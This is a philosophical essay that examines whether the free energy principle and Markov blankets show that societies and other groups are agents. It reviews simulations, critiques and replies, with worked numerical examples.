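A nurse may work in a hospital, sing in a choir and sit on a school board, while a liver cell belongs only to the liver. The procedure in the variational ecology paper puts each state in only one unit, because it chooses new internal states from those that no earlier unit contains. Applied to whole people, it would assign the nurse to the hospital or the choir and treat her other activities as exchanges with the outside.

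Labels that change over time help with someone who belongs to a hospital by day and a choir in the evening. They help less with a government minister, who belongs to a cabinet, a party and a constituency at once and may serve all three with one speech.

Splitting each person into roles would not solve this problem. If the nurse's conduct on the ward were one variable and her conduct on the school board another, both would still depend on the same memory and sleep. After a hard night on the ward she may vote differently at the board meeting, which links the two variables across the boundary between the institutions. We could instead put her in both blankets, as someone through whom the hospital and the school affect each other. That works for a few people, but in a town where most adults belong to several groups, most of them would be boundary states and the groups would have few internal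 states.

Overlap also conflicts with variational neuroethology, in which each blanket lies within a larger one. A family can be nested in a village and a village in a country, but a family with members in three countries isn't nested in any of them. Advocates could allow overlapping blankets too, but they would then have to replace the procedure for building each level from the one below, since it begins by dividing the states into units that don't overlap.

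### The analyst's choices

All these remedies depend on which data and time scale a researcher chooses before looking for a boundary. A researcher studying a firm through its emails might leave out the cleaners, who have no email accounts, and include an outside consultant who writes to everyone. A researcher using payroll records would do the opposite. An office with its door shut is almost isolated from one minute to the next, but over a year its staff read the same news as everyone else.

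In *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics* (2022), Rorot, Korbak and colleagues argue that finding a blanket of the kind the theory needs requires starting with a full formal description of the system. No one has such a description of a firm, let alone of a society. They recommend going back to using Markov blankets more modestly, as a heuristic for working with data.

A defender can answer that every science chooses its variables. Meteorologists decide to measure pressure and humidity, and storms are not arbitrary as a result. This is a fair answer, but meteorologists who use different instruments largely agree on where a storm is. The corresponding evidence for societies would be that researchers who start from emails, payments or marriages find roughly the same boundary. Where the boundaries disagree, the second premise would be true of a society under one description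 and false under another. (Whether a boundary chosen in this way belongs to the world or only to the model is a further dispute, which Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues have pressed.)

### Why a loop of sensing and acting is not enough

A firm might lack a Markov blanket even if its inside and outside had no direct links and every influence between them passed through reception or the press office.

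In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that work on the principle had used two different definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that the inside and outside never affect each other directly. The second requires that they be statistically independent once we know the current state of the boundary. They constructed some systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second, so neither implies the other.

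For example, an office receptionist gives a customer and a clerk the same piece of news at two o'clock. By three o'clock she has moved on to something else, but the customer and the clerk both remember the news. Their states are still related, and what the receptionist is doing now doesn't explain the relation.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. The customer, the receptionist and the clerk are each represented by a quantity that drifts back to its average while independent noise of equal strength disturbs it. The customer and the receptionist influence each other, and the receptionist influences the clerk, but the customer and the clerk have no contact. If the blanket were exact, the customer and the clerk would be uncorrelated once we knew the receptionist's current state. Instead, their correlation is 0.06 when each influence is half as strong as the pull towards the average,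 and 0.21 when it is nine-tenths as strong.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, analysed this problem for linear systems with weak influences between the parts. They found that the leading term in the leak is a sum of products, each multiplying a boundary state's influence on the outside by its influence on the inside. The leak disappears at this order if the products happen to cancel, or if no boundary state influences both sides. The second condition holds in a one-way loop in which the public affects only reception, reception affects only the staff, the staff affect only the press office and the press office affects only the public. It fails if the receptionist answers callers as well as taking messages, because reception then influences both the public and the staff.

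The original derivation also requires that the circulating part of a system's motion not link the inside and active states to the outside and sensory states. In the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, this condition holds only if the influences between the parts are symmetric, which is unusual for living things. Biehl and his co-authors found that if a system meets a strict version of the condition and also obeys the rules about which parts may influence which, its sensory states can't directly affect its inside and its active states can't directly affect its outside. In the firm, the staff would hear from reception only through the press office. It is then doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are the right words for these states.

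Defenders accept much of this. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that the absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derive conditions under which it does, including for some nonlinear systems. They argue that blankets may be common in large systems whose parts interact locally, because most possible links are missing and so the terms that cause leaks will usually be zero. They mention individuals interacting in a collective as a possible case, but leave it to future work to check whether realistic models meet the conditions.

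I expect that a village before the telephone came closer to this than a modern city does, since one broadcast in a city can reach a million people at once. For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa also rely on a stricter kind of locality, in which the circulating coupling between two states doesn't depend on a third. People often violate the everyday counterpart of this condition, as when a clerk speaks differently to a customer because the manager is listening.

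### Societies that never settle down

The probabilistic definition usually assumes a steady state, but England in 1500 and England in 2000 were not two samples from one stable distribution. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the steady-state version doesn't suit certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths would make the principle broadly applicable again.

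A path is the whole course of a variable over time. In the office, the receptionist's path is her complete call log, not just what she is doing at three o'clock. The log includes the news she passed on at two, so it accounts for the relation between the customer and the clerk. Beck and Ramstead explain that a fully known boundary path acts as a given external force on two otherwise separate systems. They add that systems with this structure don't generally have a blanket in their steady state.

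The path version therefore deals with both the loop and the lack of a steady state, but not with the private letter, because it still requires that inside and outside don't directly influence each other. It also assumes that the random disturbances on the two sides are independent. A heatwave that keeps both staff and customers at home violates that assumption, unless the modeller adds the weather to the boundary.

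It is also hard in practice to estimate how probable a society's path is, because this requires many comparable runs or a well-supported model of how the society changes. Researchers can get comparable runs by watching a thousand cells, but they have only one history to study for a country such as Portugal.

Under the path version, the first premise becomes easier to accept but less informative. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". A society might well have a blanket in this sense, but so would many collections of people that nobody regards as a society.

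### When everyone is connected

Friston thinks too many connections can destroy a society's boundaries. In *Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, he says of dense connectivity, "It is death", because a system in which every part is connected to every other has no Markov blankets and is only a "soup".

The graph-theoretic part of this is right. For example, a firm might have 50 members in a population of 1,000, with the same chance of a link between each member and each of the 950 outsiders. The firm's Markov blanket then consists of every outsider linked to at least one member.

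| Chance of each link | Outsiders in the blanket | Outsiders beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 904 |
| 1% | 375 | 575 |
| 10% | 945 | 5 |

At 10%, the blanket separates the firm from almost nobody. But only links across the boundary have this effect. All 50 members could talk to one another every day without adding an outsider to the blanket, so a close-knit village can have a sharp boundary.

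Friston has a separate argument for sparse connections inside an organization. Departments that work on different problems need fewer messages if they communicate mainly through shared leadership, and simpler models tend to have lower free energy. This may be good advice for a company, but it concerns efficiency and doesn't show that a company stops existing when its departments communicate too much.

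He also connects the loss of boundaries with political polarization. He expects an even split when finer divisions disappear, and cites the 52–48 Brexit vote as an example. Referendums are weak evidence for this, since the ballot offers only two options and governments tend to hold referendums on questions that already divide the public.

His view also makes the second premise harder to defend. If social media have dissolved the boundaries between groups as much as he fears, many present-day societies have weaker blankets than earlier societies did, so the argument for treating them as agents is weaker too.

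### Looking for a blanket in data

Researchers could settle some of these questions by measurement. Beck and Ramstead tested their algorithm on a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a mathematical model of chaotic motion), and a simulated cell, none of which is a social group. Ramstead and his earlier co-authors had suggested applying their procedure to social media links, but they illustrated it only with an abstract diagram. Friston describes the application to societies as under-explored, or at best provisional.

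Researchers already have statistical tests for working out which variables depend on which, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) surveys them. To test whether reception and the press office form a firm's blanket, one could collect their full records and check whether employees' internal messages improve predictions of what customers do next, compared with using the records alone. If they do, either information is leaking past the supposed blanket or employees and customers are both responding to something else, such as the news. If they don't, the blanket may be real, or the sample may be too small to reveal a leak.

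The researcher could learn more than a single test would show by comparing the leak across the firm's official boundary with the leak across the boundaries of many randomly chosen groups of the same size. If the firm leaked much less than the random groups, even as its staff changed, that would be good evidence that it is a distinct thing in roughly the sense required for the argument. The same comparison for a whole society would require records of nearly everything that passes between its members and foreigners.

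## The free energy of the members and the free energy of the group

Even if a firm has a Markov blanket, we have to decide which free energy is the firm's own before we can ask whether the firm minimizes it. The simplest answer is the sum of its members' free energies, but this sum can fall while the firm gets worse at predicting its surroundings.

### Adding up the members

Ramstead and colleagues rely on this sum in their paper on variational ecology. They describe variational free energy as an extensive quantity, one that grows with the size of a system as mass and volume do. They conclude that we can describe a group by adding up its members' free energies. That conclusion would supply the step missing from their argument about niches.

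Their illustration is a simulation, first published in 2015, of eight cells that arrange themselves into a target shape. All eight have the same generative model, which specifies the chemical signals that a cell should sense and give off at each place in the shape. A cell doesn't know in advance which place is its own, so it moves about, senses the others' signals, and updates its belief about where it belongs. Because the cells observe one another's signals, they have to find their places together. The total free energy falls as they do this. When every cell has found its place, each one's surprise is at its lowest and the group has the target shape.

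Lowering the total free energy produces the collective result here only because the modellers gave every cell a model of the finished shape. Few human groups have such a shared model. The employees of a firm, for example, know their own jobs but usually have quite different pictures of the whole firm.

### When the sum misleads

Ramstead and colleagues compare adding the members' free energies to the way statisticians accumulate evidence from one source after another. Statisticians can simply add up the evidence only if the sources are independent under their model, and the same is true of free energy. Suppose two members with free energies F₁ and F₂ observe o₁ and o₂ and have beliefs about hidden states s₁ and s₂. The free energy of the pair equals F₁ + F₂ if the pair's generative model is a product of two separate models, p(o₁, s₁) p(o₂, s₂), and its belief is also a product, q(s₁) q(s₂).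 If the pair's model links the members, the pair's free energy generally differs from F₁ + F₂.

Two fair coins that always land the same way are a simple example. A model of one coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, so a head has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and the sum for two heads is 1.39. A model of the pair also gives two heads a probability of 0.5, so the joint surprise is 0.69. The sum is larger because it counts the same information twice. Similarly, if a thousand people in a town read the same headline, adding up their surprises counts the headline a thousand times.

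The eight cells aren't independent either. If a model allows each cell to be in any of eight places regardless of the others, every arrangement has a surprise of 8 × ln 8, or 16.6 nats. If the model includes the rule that each place holds exactly one cell, only 40,320 arrangements are possible, each with a surprise of 10.6 nats. The difference of 6.0 nats comes from the relations between the cells, which a model of one cell at a time leaves out.

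The sum can also omit what matters most to a group. Suppose the ten members of a bank's risk committee observe only one another's messages. Each correctly expects the others to say that house prices will keep rising, and gives the messages that arrive a probability of 0.99. Each member's surprise is then 0.01 nats, and the total is 0.10. But prices are actually falling, and the members' model gives that a probability of only 0.1, which is a surprise of 2.30 nats that the sum leaves out.

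A group can also do better than its members do on average. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their office might publish the average, 0.5. When it rains, the forecasters' surprises are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the office's surprise is 0.69. The surprise of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average of the forecasters' surprises.

Waade and colleagues, who include Friston, also call free energy extensive. But they call it "an outstanding question" whether a group's free energy under its own model equals the sum of its members' free energies. The coin example shows that the equality can't hold in general. It may still hold approximately for some groups, most plausibly those whose members observe different things and have little influence on one another, but these are also the groups that look least like single agents.

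### Two agents looking for food

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) measured a group's free energy separately from its members' success. Their simulation has two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has two equally desirable targets, one shared with its partner and one of its own, and must infer its position on the ring from a chemical sensor. One agent has a very good sensor and the other a very poor one.

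The researchers then varied two abilities. The first, theory of mind, let the weak agent infer where both agents were by watching its partner's movements and using its knowledge of the partner's desires. The second, goal alignment, made both agents give up their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

| Abilities | Weak agent | Free energy of the group |
|---|---|---|
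| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | High |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Lower |
| Both | Clearly better | Lowest |

Theory of mind on its own helped a member but not the group, largely because of how Kaufmann and colleagues defined the group's free energy. They imagined many copies of the pair, recorded each agent's distance from the food, and measured the divergence between these distances and a bell curve centred on the food. The researchers chose this bell curve as the group's generative model. Agents that have given up their private targets will naturally end up closer to the shared one.

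A different model of the group could have reversed the result. Suppose, to simplify, that the group's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an agent being at the shared target and 0.1 to it being at a private one. The divergence is 0.51 if half the agents end up at each, and 0.11 if all of them go to the shared target. But if crowding would exhaust the shared food, a modeller might instead assign 0.5 to each. For the same behaviour, the divergence would then be zero if the agents split evenly and 0.69 if all of them go to the shared target.

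Kaufmann and colleagues criticize earlier simulations for building the collective outcome into the members, as the eight-cell model does. Their agents have more freedom, but the researchers still switched on goal alignment by hand. The group also has no sensory or active states. An entire run counts as one step of inference, in which the group can only rearrange its members. The researchers outline, but did not build, a version in which the group would also respond to and act on its environment.

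### A shoal with no goal of its own

A group can also move as one without a free energy being defined for it. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023) simulated animals that each track the average distance to their neighbours in four sectors of their field of view. Each animal expects these distances to return to a certain value. It turns towards its neighbours when they are further away than it predicts, and away when they are too close. The model has no rule for matching the neighbours' direction and no target for the group.

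Groups of 50 such animals stayed together and, depending on the settings, travelled in one direction, circled a common centre or swarmed without order. Circling became more common when the animals treated their sensory information as more precise, but the groups tended to break up at very high or very low precision.

The simulated groups could also find targets that most of their members could not sense. In another experiment, the researchers let some members of a group of 30 sense their distance from a target, and counted a trial as successful if the group reached it within 15 seconds without splitting up. Groups succeeded most often when members gave moderate weight to what their neighbours were doing. Members ignored the informed ones if they gave it too much weight, and the group split up if they gave it too little.

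Each animal in these simulations lowers its own free energy rather than the group's total. Suppose two fish swim along a line, and each fish's penalty is the square of the difference between the actual distance separating them and the distance it expects. The first fish expects 1 metre and the second expects 2 metres. The total penalty is lowest at 1.5 metres, where it is 0.50. But if the second fish corrects its errors twice as fast as the first, they settle 1.67 metres apart, with a total penalty of 0.56. The first fish keeps chasing the second, which keeps retreating, so the pair travels steadily in a direction that neither set out to go.

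Heins, Millidge and their co-authors present their model as a proof of concept and leave fitting it to real animals for later work. The model is still a counterexample to the idea that coordinated movement must come from a goal of the group, although someone who saw only the circling shoal might well suppose that the shoal was trying to circle.

### An exact match and how it breaks

In one special case, researchers have derived an exact relation between what members infer and what their group infers. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, built a network of agents that each hold one of two opinions, +1 or −1. An agent sees its neighbours' opinions and assumes that a single hidden cause, roughly the prevailing opinion, lies behind them all. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that this cause is +1, then adopts +1 with that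 probability:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

Here Δ is the number of neighbours who hold +1 minus the number who hold −1, γ is how reliable the agent thinks its neighbours are, and ζ is the agent's initial leaning. With no initial leaning and a γ of 0.5, an agent with three neighbours who hold +1 and one who holds −1 adopts +1 with a probability of 0.88.

A Boltzmann machine, a type of network used in machine learning, follows the same formula. It assigns an energy to every combination of opinions, and lower-energy combinations are more probable. If a researcher fixes some agents' opinions as data, the changing opinions of the others are samples from the Bayesian posterior given those data. The group therefore carries out an inference that no single agent does.

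The match holds only if any two agents consider each other equally reliable, the agents update one at a time, and each has exactly this kind of generative model. Timing matters even with two agents. If neither has an initial leaning and γ is 1.5, each copies the other with a probability of 0.95. In the long run, they agree 95% of the time if they take turns, but only 50% of the time if they update simultaneously, because two agents who disagree will usually swap opinions.

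Equal trust is an even less realistic condition for people. Patients usually rely on their doctors' medical opinions more than doctors rely on their patients'. Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, argue that a similar group-level distribution holds even when influence is unequal. In their network, whose members can take any value between −1 and +1, the long-run distribution depends only on the average of the two influences that each pair of members have on each other. Any difference between those influences makes the network circulate among equally probable states.

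This result widens the range of groups that might qualify, but it assumes that the circulation leaves the long-run distribution unchanged, which isn't true of all networks. Suppose that in the two-opinion network the first agent has a γ of 1.5 for the second, the second ignores the first, and either is equally likely to update next. The two agents then agree 73% of the time, whereas averaging the two influences would predict 82%.

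Even where the match is exact, Heins, Klein and their co-authors write that "the higher level is not an active inference agent". It infers hidden states but doesn't choose actions based on what it infers. They point out that this conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents at every level. Their network is made entirely of such agents, so it is a counterexample to the idea that they always form a larger one.

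### A gambler made of many voters

Waade and colleagues gave a simulated group observations and actions, then asked what generative model would account for its behaviour. They studied the group with a method from computational psychiatry, in which researchers record what a person sees and does during a task and look for the model settings that best explain the person's choices.

The task is a three-armed bandit, a gambling machine with three levers. One lever gives the preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and the other two give it with probability 0.2. After each pull, a sensory agent passes the outcome to the internal agents, and each of them votes for a lever. An active agent counts the votes and pulls one lever at random, choosing each lever with a probability equal to that lever's share of the vote. If three of four internal agents vote for the best lever, the group has a 75% chance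 of pulling it.

The researchers imposed the group's boundary. Their program gives the internal agents no way to see or touch the machine, and the sensory and active agents follow simple rules that the researchers wrote. The researchers therefore assumed the Markov blanket that is so hard to find around a real firm. The simulation also lacks the separation of time scales between the group and its members that de Vries requires before counting several agents as one. The internal agents know the odds from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

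Waade and colleagues estimated one setting of the group's model, the action precision α, which measures decisiveness. In effect, an agent raises the probability it has assigned to each lever to the power α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it has assigned 0.9 to the best lever and 0.05 to each of the others. It then picks the best lever 90% of the time if α is 1 and 68% of the time if α is 0.5. If α is 0, it chooses at random.

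They first checked the method on simulated agents whose α they knew. The estimates were accurate when the true α was between 0 and 1. When it was above 1, the estimates clustered around 2 or 4 regardless of the true value, because an agent that always picks the best lever behaves the same way however high its α is. The researchers then ran four experiments, each with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 100 internal agents.

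| Change to the basic set-up | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|
| None: all internal agents are identical | The same as the members' α |
| Members differ in α | Rises with the members' average α, but less than proportionally |
| The lever with the most votes always wins | Rises much faster than the members' α, especially in large groups |
| Members differ in which outcome they prefer | Much lower |

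The first result follows from the voting rule. If each member picks the best lever 68% of the time, that lever gets 68% of the votes on average, and the active agent also pulls it 68% of the time. Waade and colleagues expected this and treated it as a check on the method.

They offer two possible reasons why the second relation is less than proportional. Their method of generating groups put more members below the average α than above it, and differences between high values of α have little effect on behaviour. In the example above, a member with an α of 0 picks the best lever 33% of the time and one with an α of 1 picks it 90% of the time. Together they pick it 62% of the time, as a single agent with an α of 0.40 would, which is below their average α of 0.5.

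The third experiment shows most clearly that a group can differ from its members. Four members with an α of 0.5 each pick the best lever 68% of the time. If the lever with the most votes wins and chance decides ties, the group picks the best lever 83% of the time, like a single agent with an α of 0.79. A group of 100 such members would pick it almost every time. The members are no more decisive than before and only the method of counting votes has changed, so a theory of the group has to include its rules as well as its members.

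In the fourth experiment, the estimated α fell because the members' votes contradicted one another. Suppose half the members want the usual outcome and always vote for the best lever, while the other half want the opposite outcome and split their votes evenly between the other two levers. The levers then get 50%, 25% and 25% of the votes, the same pattern that a group of identical members with an α of 0.24 would produce. Someone who sees only the levers would think the divided group was hesitant, even though each member has a definite preference.

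The sum of the members' free energies can also be a poor guide to action when the group is divided. Suppose 100 members are evenly split between two outcomes, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcome it prefers. Whichever outcome occurs, 50 members have a surprise of 0.11 nats and 50 have a surprise of 2.30, so the total is always about 120 and gives the group no reason to choose one lever over another. If a group-level model instead gives the usual outcome a probability of 0.9, the group's surprise is 0.11 for that outcome and 2.30 for the other, so the group has a reason to pull the lever most likely to produce the usual outcome.

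None of the four experiments measured this difference, because Waade and colleagues compared values of α, not free energies. They also fitted only one type of model, which they knew suited the task. They acknowledge that different models can produce the same behaviour and that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment. Their results support the modelling claim, since one number describes much of how 100 voters behave together. It is harder to say whether the group has a generative model in any further sense, because the researchers would have obtained an estimate of α from any sequence of pulls.

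### Models fitted to groups in 2026

Two studies from 2026 go further in fitting models to groups. *Physics of Agents* fitted a rule to real groups of AI agents that influenced one another's opinions over several rounds. An agent's chance of holding an opinion in the next round is a logistic function of the influences acting on it now, a rule similar to the one in the opinion network of Heins, Klein and their co-authors. The researchers started from the agents' actual first opinions, ran the rule for eight rounds, and sorted the resulting groups into types, such as those with a persistent majority.

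The rule produced a mix of types close to the real one, with a largest gap of about ten percentage points. But it did not reliably predict which type each group would become, partly because repeated runs of the real groups often turned out differently. It also overestimated how many agents switched back and forth, though this error largely cancelled out at the group level. These results are good evidence that simple statistics can describe a population of groups, but they are not evidence of a group-level free energy, because the rule describes how each agent responds to influence. The rule also updates all the opinions in a round at once, so it does not exactly match a Boltzmann machine.

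*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) gives a generative model for a whole group, although the group is a simulated school of fish. The fish are based on golden shiners, a small species that prefers dim water. Each simulated fish swims more slowly in darker water and responds to its neighbours, but none estimates which direction is darker. The school still finds and follows moving patches of shade.

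In Heins's model, the fishes' speeds are the school's observations, and the direction of increasing darkness is the hidden state. If a fish on the east side is slower than one on the west side, the water is probably darker to the east. Two fish show only how the light changes along the line between them, so finding the direction requires at least one more fish off that line. The model combines estimates from several parts of the school and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

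The estimates averaged 0.97 for schools of 64 fish but only 0.54 for schools of 256, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true direction. The larger schools are spread over water where the direction varies from place to place. The model also became overconfident as schools grew. In schools of 128, its squared errors were about three times as large as its stated uncertainty implied. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the estimates depend on which fish is slow and where it is.

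A model that combined the inferred direction with the school's tendency to keep going the same way also predicted where the school went next. Under certain conditions, a school that preferred low light and minimized expected free energy one step ahead would show this pull towards darkness. Heins calculated the estimates from outside the school, so it is still a hypothesis that the school's own movements carry out this inference. Data could refute this hypothesis, which is about the group and requires no inference by the members. In the earlier model of shoals, each animal had a free energy but the group did not. Here the school has a generative model and the fish have only rules for speed and steering, so the members have no free energies to add up.

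## Explanation or redescription

Heins's model of the fish school would be wrong if real schools turned the other way. The third premise of the argument for group agents is much less specific and so harder to refute. If everything with a Markov blanket minimizes free energy, a school minimizes it whether it swims into bright light or finds the shade. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which links the free energy principle to a theory of consciousness, names this generality as the core criticism of the principle.

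### The objection as an argument

The redescription objection has two premises.

1. If we can describe every persisting system as minimizing free energy, then saying so of a society rules out nothing that a persisting society might do.
2. A statement that rules out nothing explains nothing.

It follows that calling a society a free-energy minimizer explains nothing about it.

Some of what advocates have written supports the first premise. Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological". *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) says the mathematics formalizes a truism, that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average". It also says that a thing which moves into uncharacteristic states no longer exists as that thing. The Republic of Venice lasted about a thousand years, until Napoleon ended it in 1797. On this view,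 it kept to its characteristic states while it survived and left them when it fell. That would be just as true if it had fallen in 1697, so it doesn't explain the date.

The second premise is too strong if it means that such a statement is useless. Any firm can keep its accounts by double entry, recording each payment once as a debit and once as a credit. Someone who learns only that a firm does this can't infer what it sells or whether it will survive. But the method makes errors easier to find, and a bank can use it to compare a shipyard with a bakery. The free energy principle might be useful to social scientists in the same way, as a common notation for building models. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the principle alone explains why a society behaves as it does.

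### Boundaries in the model and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) make a more detailed criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" to mean two things. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is the actual boundary between an agent and its environment. In one example of a Pearl blanket, a burglar or a neighbour's cat can set off a motion-sensitive alarm. Once we know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change the probability that the alarm went off. Knowing about the movement makes the cat and the alarm statistically independent, but the movement isn't a physical barrier between them.

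A Markov blanket can differ from a physical boundary, as in the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the spinal neurons that make the leg kick respond to the hammer and also to commands from the patient's brain. In a network diagram of these influences, the Markov blanket of the brain's command includes the spinal neurons, because the command affects them, and the hammer, because it affects the same neurons. Anyone who takes the blanket to be the patient's boundary must therefore count the doctor's hammer as part of that boundary. Similarly, if two bakeries' output together determines the price of bread in a town, the blanket of one bakery's output includes the output of its competitor.

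Which blankets a researcher finds also depends on the model they use. The particles in Friston's simulated soup interacted both electrochemically and through mechanical forces, but he used only the electrochemical interactions to decide which particles were connected. In a preprint of their article, Bruineberg and colleagues note that he gave no justification for this choice. They also point out that Ramstead and his co-authors call blankets a result of a system's own dynamics in one passage, but speak of "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens* in another. If a researcher can place a blanket anywhere, doing so does not amount to discovering a boundary.

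Someone who wants to use blankets to find real boundaries could be a literalist, a realist or an instrumentalist. Literalists hold that the world itself is a network of nested blankets, which is a metaphysical theory that the statistics do not prove. Realists hold that blankets represent real boundaries. They therefore need a reason for choosing one model over another, and anyone with such a reason may already know where the boundary is. Instrumentalists claim only that it is useful to model the world as if it were a network of nested blankets.

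Some realists propose counting only the blankets of systems that minimize free energy, but this excludes very little. Researchers have shown that the description fits a Watt governor, the pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Others have applied Friston blankets to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that advocates face a dilemma. If advocates treat a Markov blanket as only a statistical tool, it is harmless, but finding one around a society doesn't show that the society has a real boundary. If they treat it as a real boundary, they need further premises about how the mathematics corresponds to the world, and their conclusions may rest mainly on those premises. For France, these premises might concern citizenship, taxation and border controls, which are good reasons to treat France as a unit with or without a Markov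 blanket.

In one of the many commentaries published with the article, Javier Sánchez-Cañizares replies that physicists always have to assume a division between a system and its environment, and find out afterwards whether the assumption works. This is a fair defence of drawing a provisional boundary around a society, but the evidence for the boundary is then the success of the resulting model. An advocate therefore has to produce a successful model.

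Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, denies that philosophical arguments based on the free energy principle depend essentially on Markov blankets, or that they tend to draw strong metaphysical claims from innocuous formal assumptions. He may be right about many arguments concerning life and mind, but the argument for group agents does start from Markov blankets and draws from them a claim about what societies are.

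### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue that the free energy principle is just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. Bayesian inference normally involves someone who has data and wants to know what caused them. With a Markov blanket, the outside stands in for the hidden cause, the blanket for the data, and the inside for the person drawing the conclusion. A correlation between inside and outside then looks like a belief.

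The amount of grain in a town's storehouses depends on recent harvests, so a modeller can interpret it as the town's estimate of how good those harvests were. The estimate may be accurate. But the modeller could interpret the grain this way even if nobody in the town ever looked inside the storehouses, so the interpretation is no evidence that the town believes anything.

They also object that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. Suppose a model has the town "perceive" a bad harvest and "act" by buying grain abroad. The modeller has then assumed that the news arrives, that the merchants trust it and that their ships come back, all of which an economic historian would want to explain.

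Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, replies that the argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that more recent work on the principle answers the objections. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) takes the criticism further, arguing that even if we accept Friston blankets as a theoretical construct, they don't support what advocates claim for them.

### One kind of blanket or two

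In his commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston writes that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same thing, applied to static networks in the first case and to systems that change over time in the second. He gives the present as an example of a Markov blanket, because it separates the past from the future. Ramstead, in another commentary, compares the blankets to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers and the real numbers, even though there are no natural numbers between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers.

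This is a good answer to the charge that advocates have invented a new mathematical object, but it doesn't settle what the object represents. The same number can be a measurement in one place and only a label in another, as 7 is on a thermometer and on a front door.

The two defenders also describe the principle's status differently. Friston says that it uses blankets "in an ontologically robust sense", to model the actual boundaries of living systems. He adds that no blanket is privileged, but that the choice of blanket isn't arbitrary. Ramstead says that the principle is physics rather than metaphysics, and is compatible with treating all scientific models as useful fictions. In 2019, however, he and his co-authors had called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". Treating models as useful fictions is easier to defend, but someone who does so cannot infer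 that a society is an agent from a model that represents it as one.

### The comparison with least action

Many defenders concede that no observation could refute the principle itself and compare it with the principle of least action. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains why such a principle can still be valuable. A physicist can write down the action for a system that nobody has observed, or even for imaginary laws of physics, and work out how things would move.

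Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. A physicist can calculate that it rose 4.9 metres on Earth, and that on the Moon a throw lasting two seconds would reach only 0.8 metres. The calculation requires the strength of gravity, which the physicist can measure separately, for example by timing a pendulum. A model of a society requires the distribution of states that the society prefers, but researchers can often estimate this distribution only from what the society has done. If they infer a preference for monarchy from four centuries of kings, they can use the model to predict another king, but they could make the same prediction from any other summary of those four centuries.

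Specific models built on the principle can fail, so the redescription objection does not apply to them. But their success may not be evidence for the principle. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that applications differ in their generative models, approximations and proposed neural mechanisms. Rival theories share some of these assumptions, and others are made only for convenience. A free-energy model of a bus company might predict delays well because it includes the weather and roadworks. If a simple regression with the same two variables does equally well, the model's success is no evidence that the company minimizes free energy.

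The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin, another commentator on the 2022 article, quotes the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin's warning that "a theory that can explain everything explains nothing". He also observes that no single aberrant finding could refute Darwin's theory. Natural selection gained its standing through many specific explanations, such as why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The free energy principle could gain a similar standing in the social sciences if models of particular groups succeeded where other models failed.

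### What "as if" means

Writings on the principle often use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says that "as if" implies a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and at that scale this describes its movement exactly, but someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston argues that inference under a generative model likewise describes the activity of large groups of neurons exactly, at a suitable scale.

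Ramstead and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea to answer the complaint that advocates confuse the map with the territory, or a scientific model with the thing it represents. On their account, the principle is a map of things that themselves act like maps. If a brain models its surroundings, a scientist can describe it as doing so without confusing the scientific model with the brain.

However, their notion of representation is very thin, because anything we can model as estimating a quantity counts as representing it. By this standard, the level of grain in the storehouses represents the harvest. They suggest that "estimator" might be a better term than "belief" and accept that most things behave like maps at some level of description.

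The reply protects the modelling claim from the charge of confusion, because a sociologist may describe a society as if it were inferring something if the description fits. But Friston's exact equivalence concerns brains, and a researcher would have to show that something similar holds for a particular society at some scale. Even then, if the same equations describe a society both as drawing inferences and as simply changing under various influences, they give us no reason to prefer the first description.

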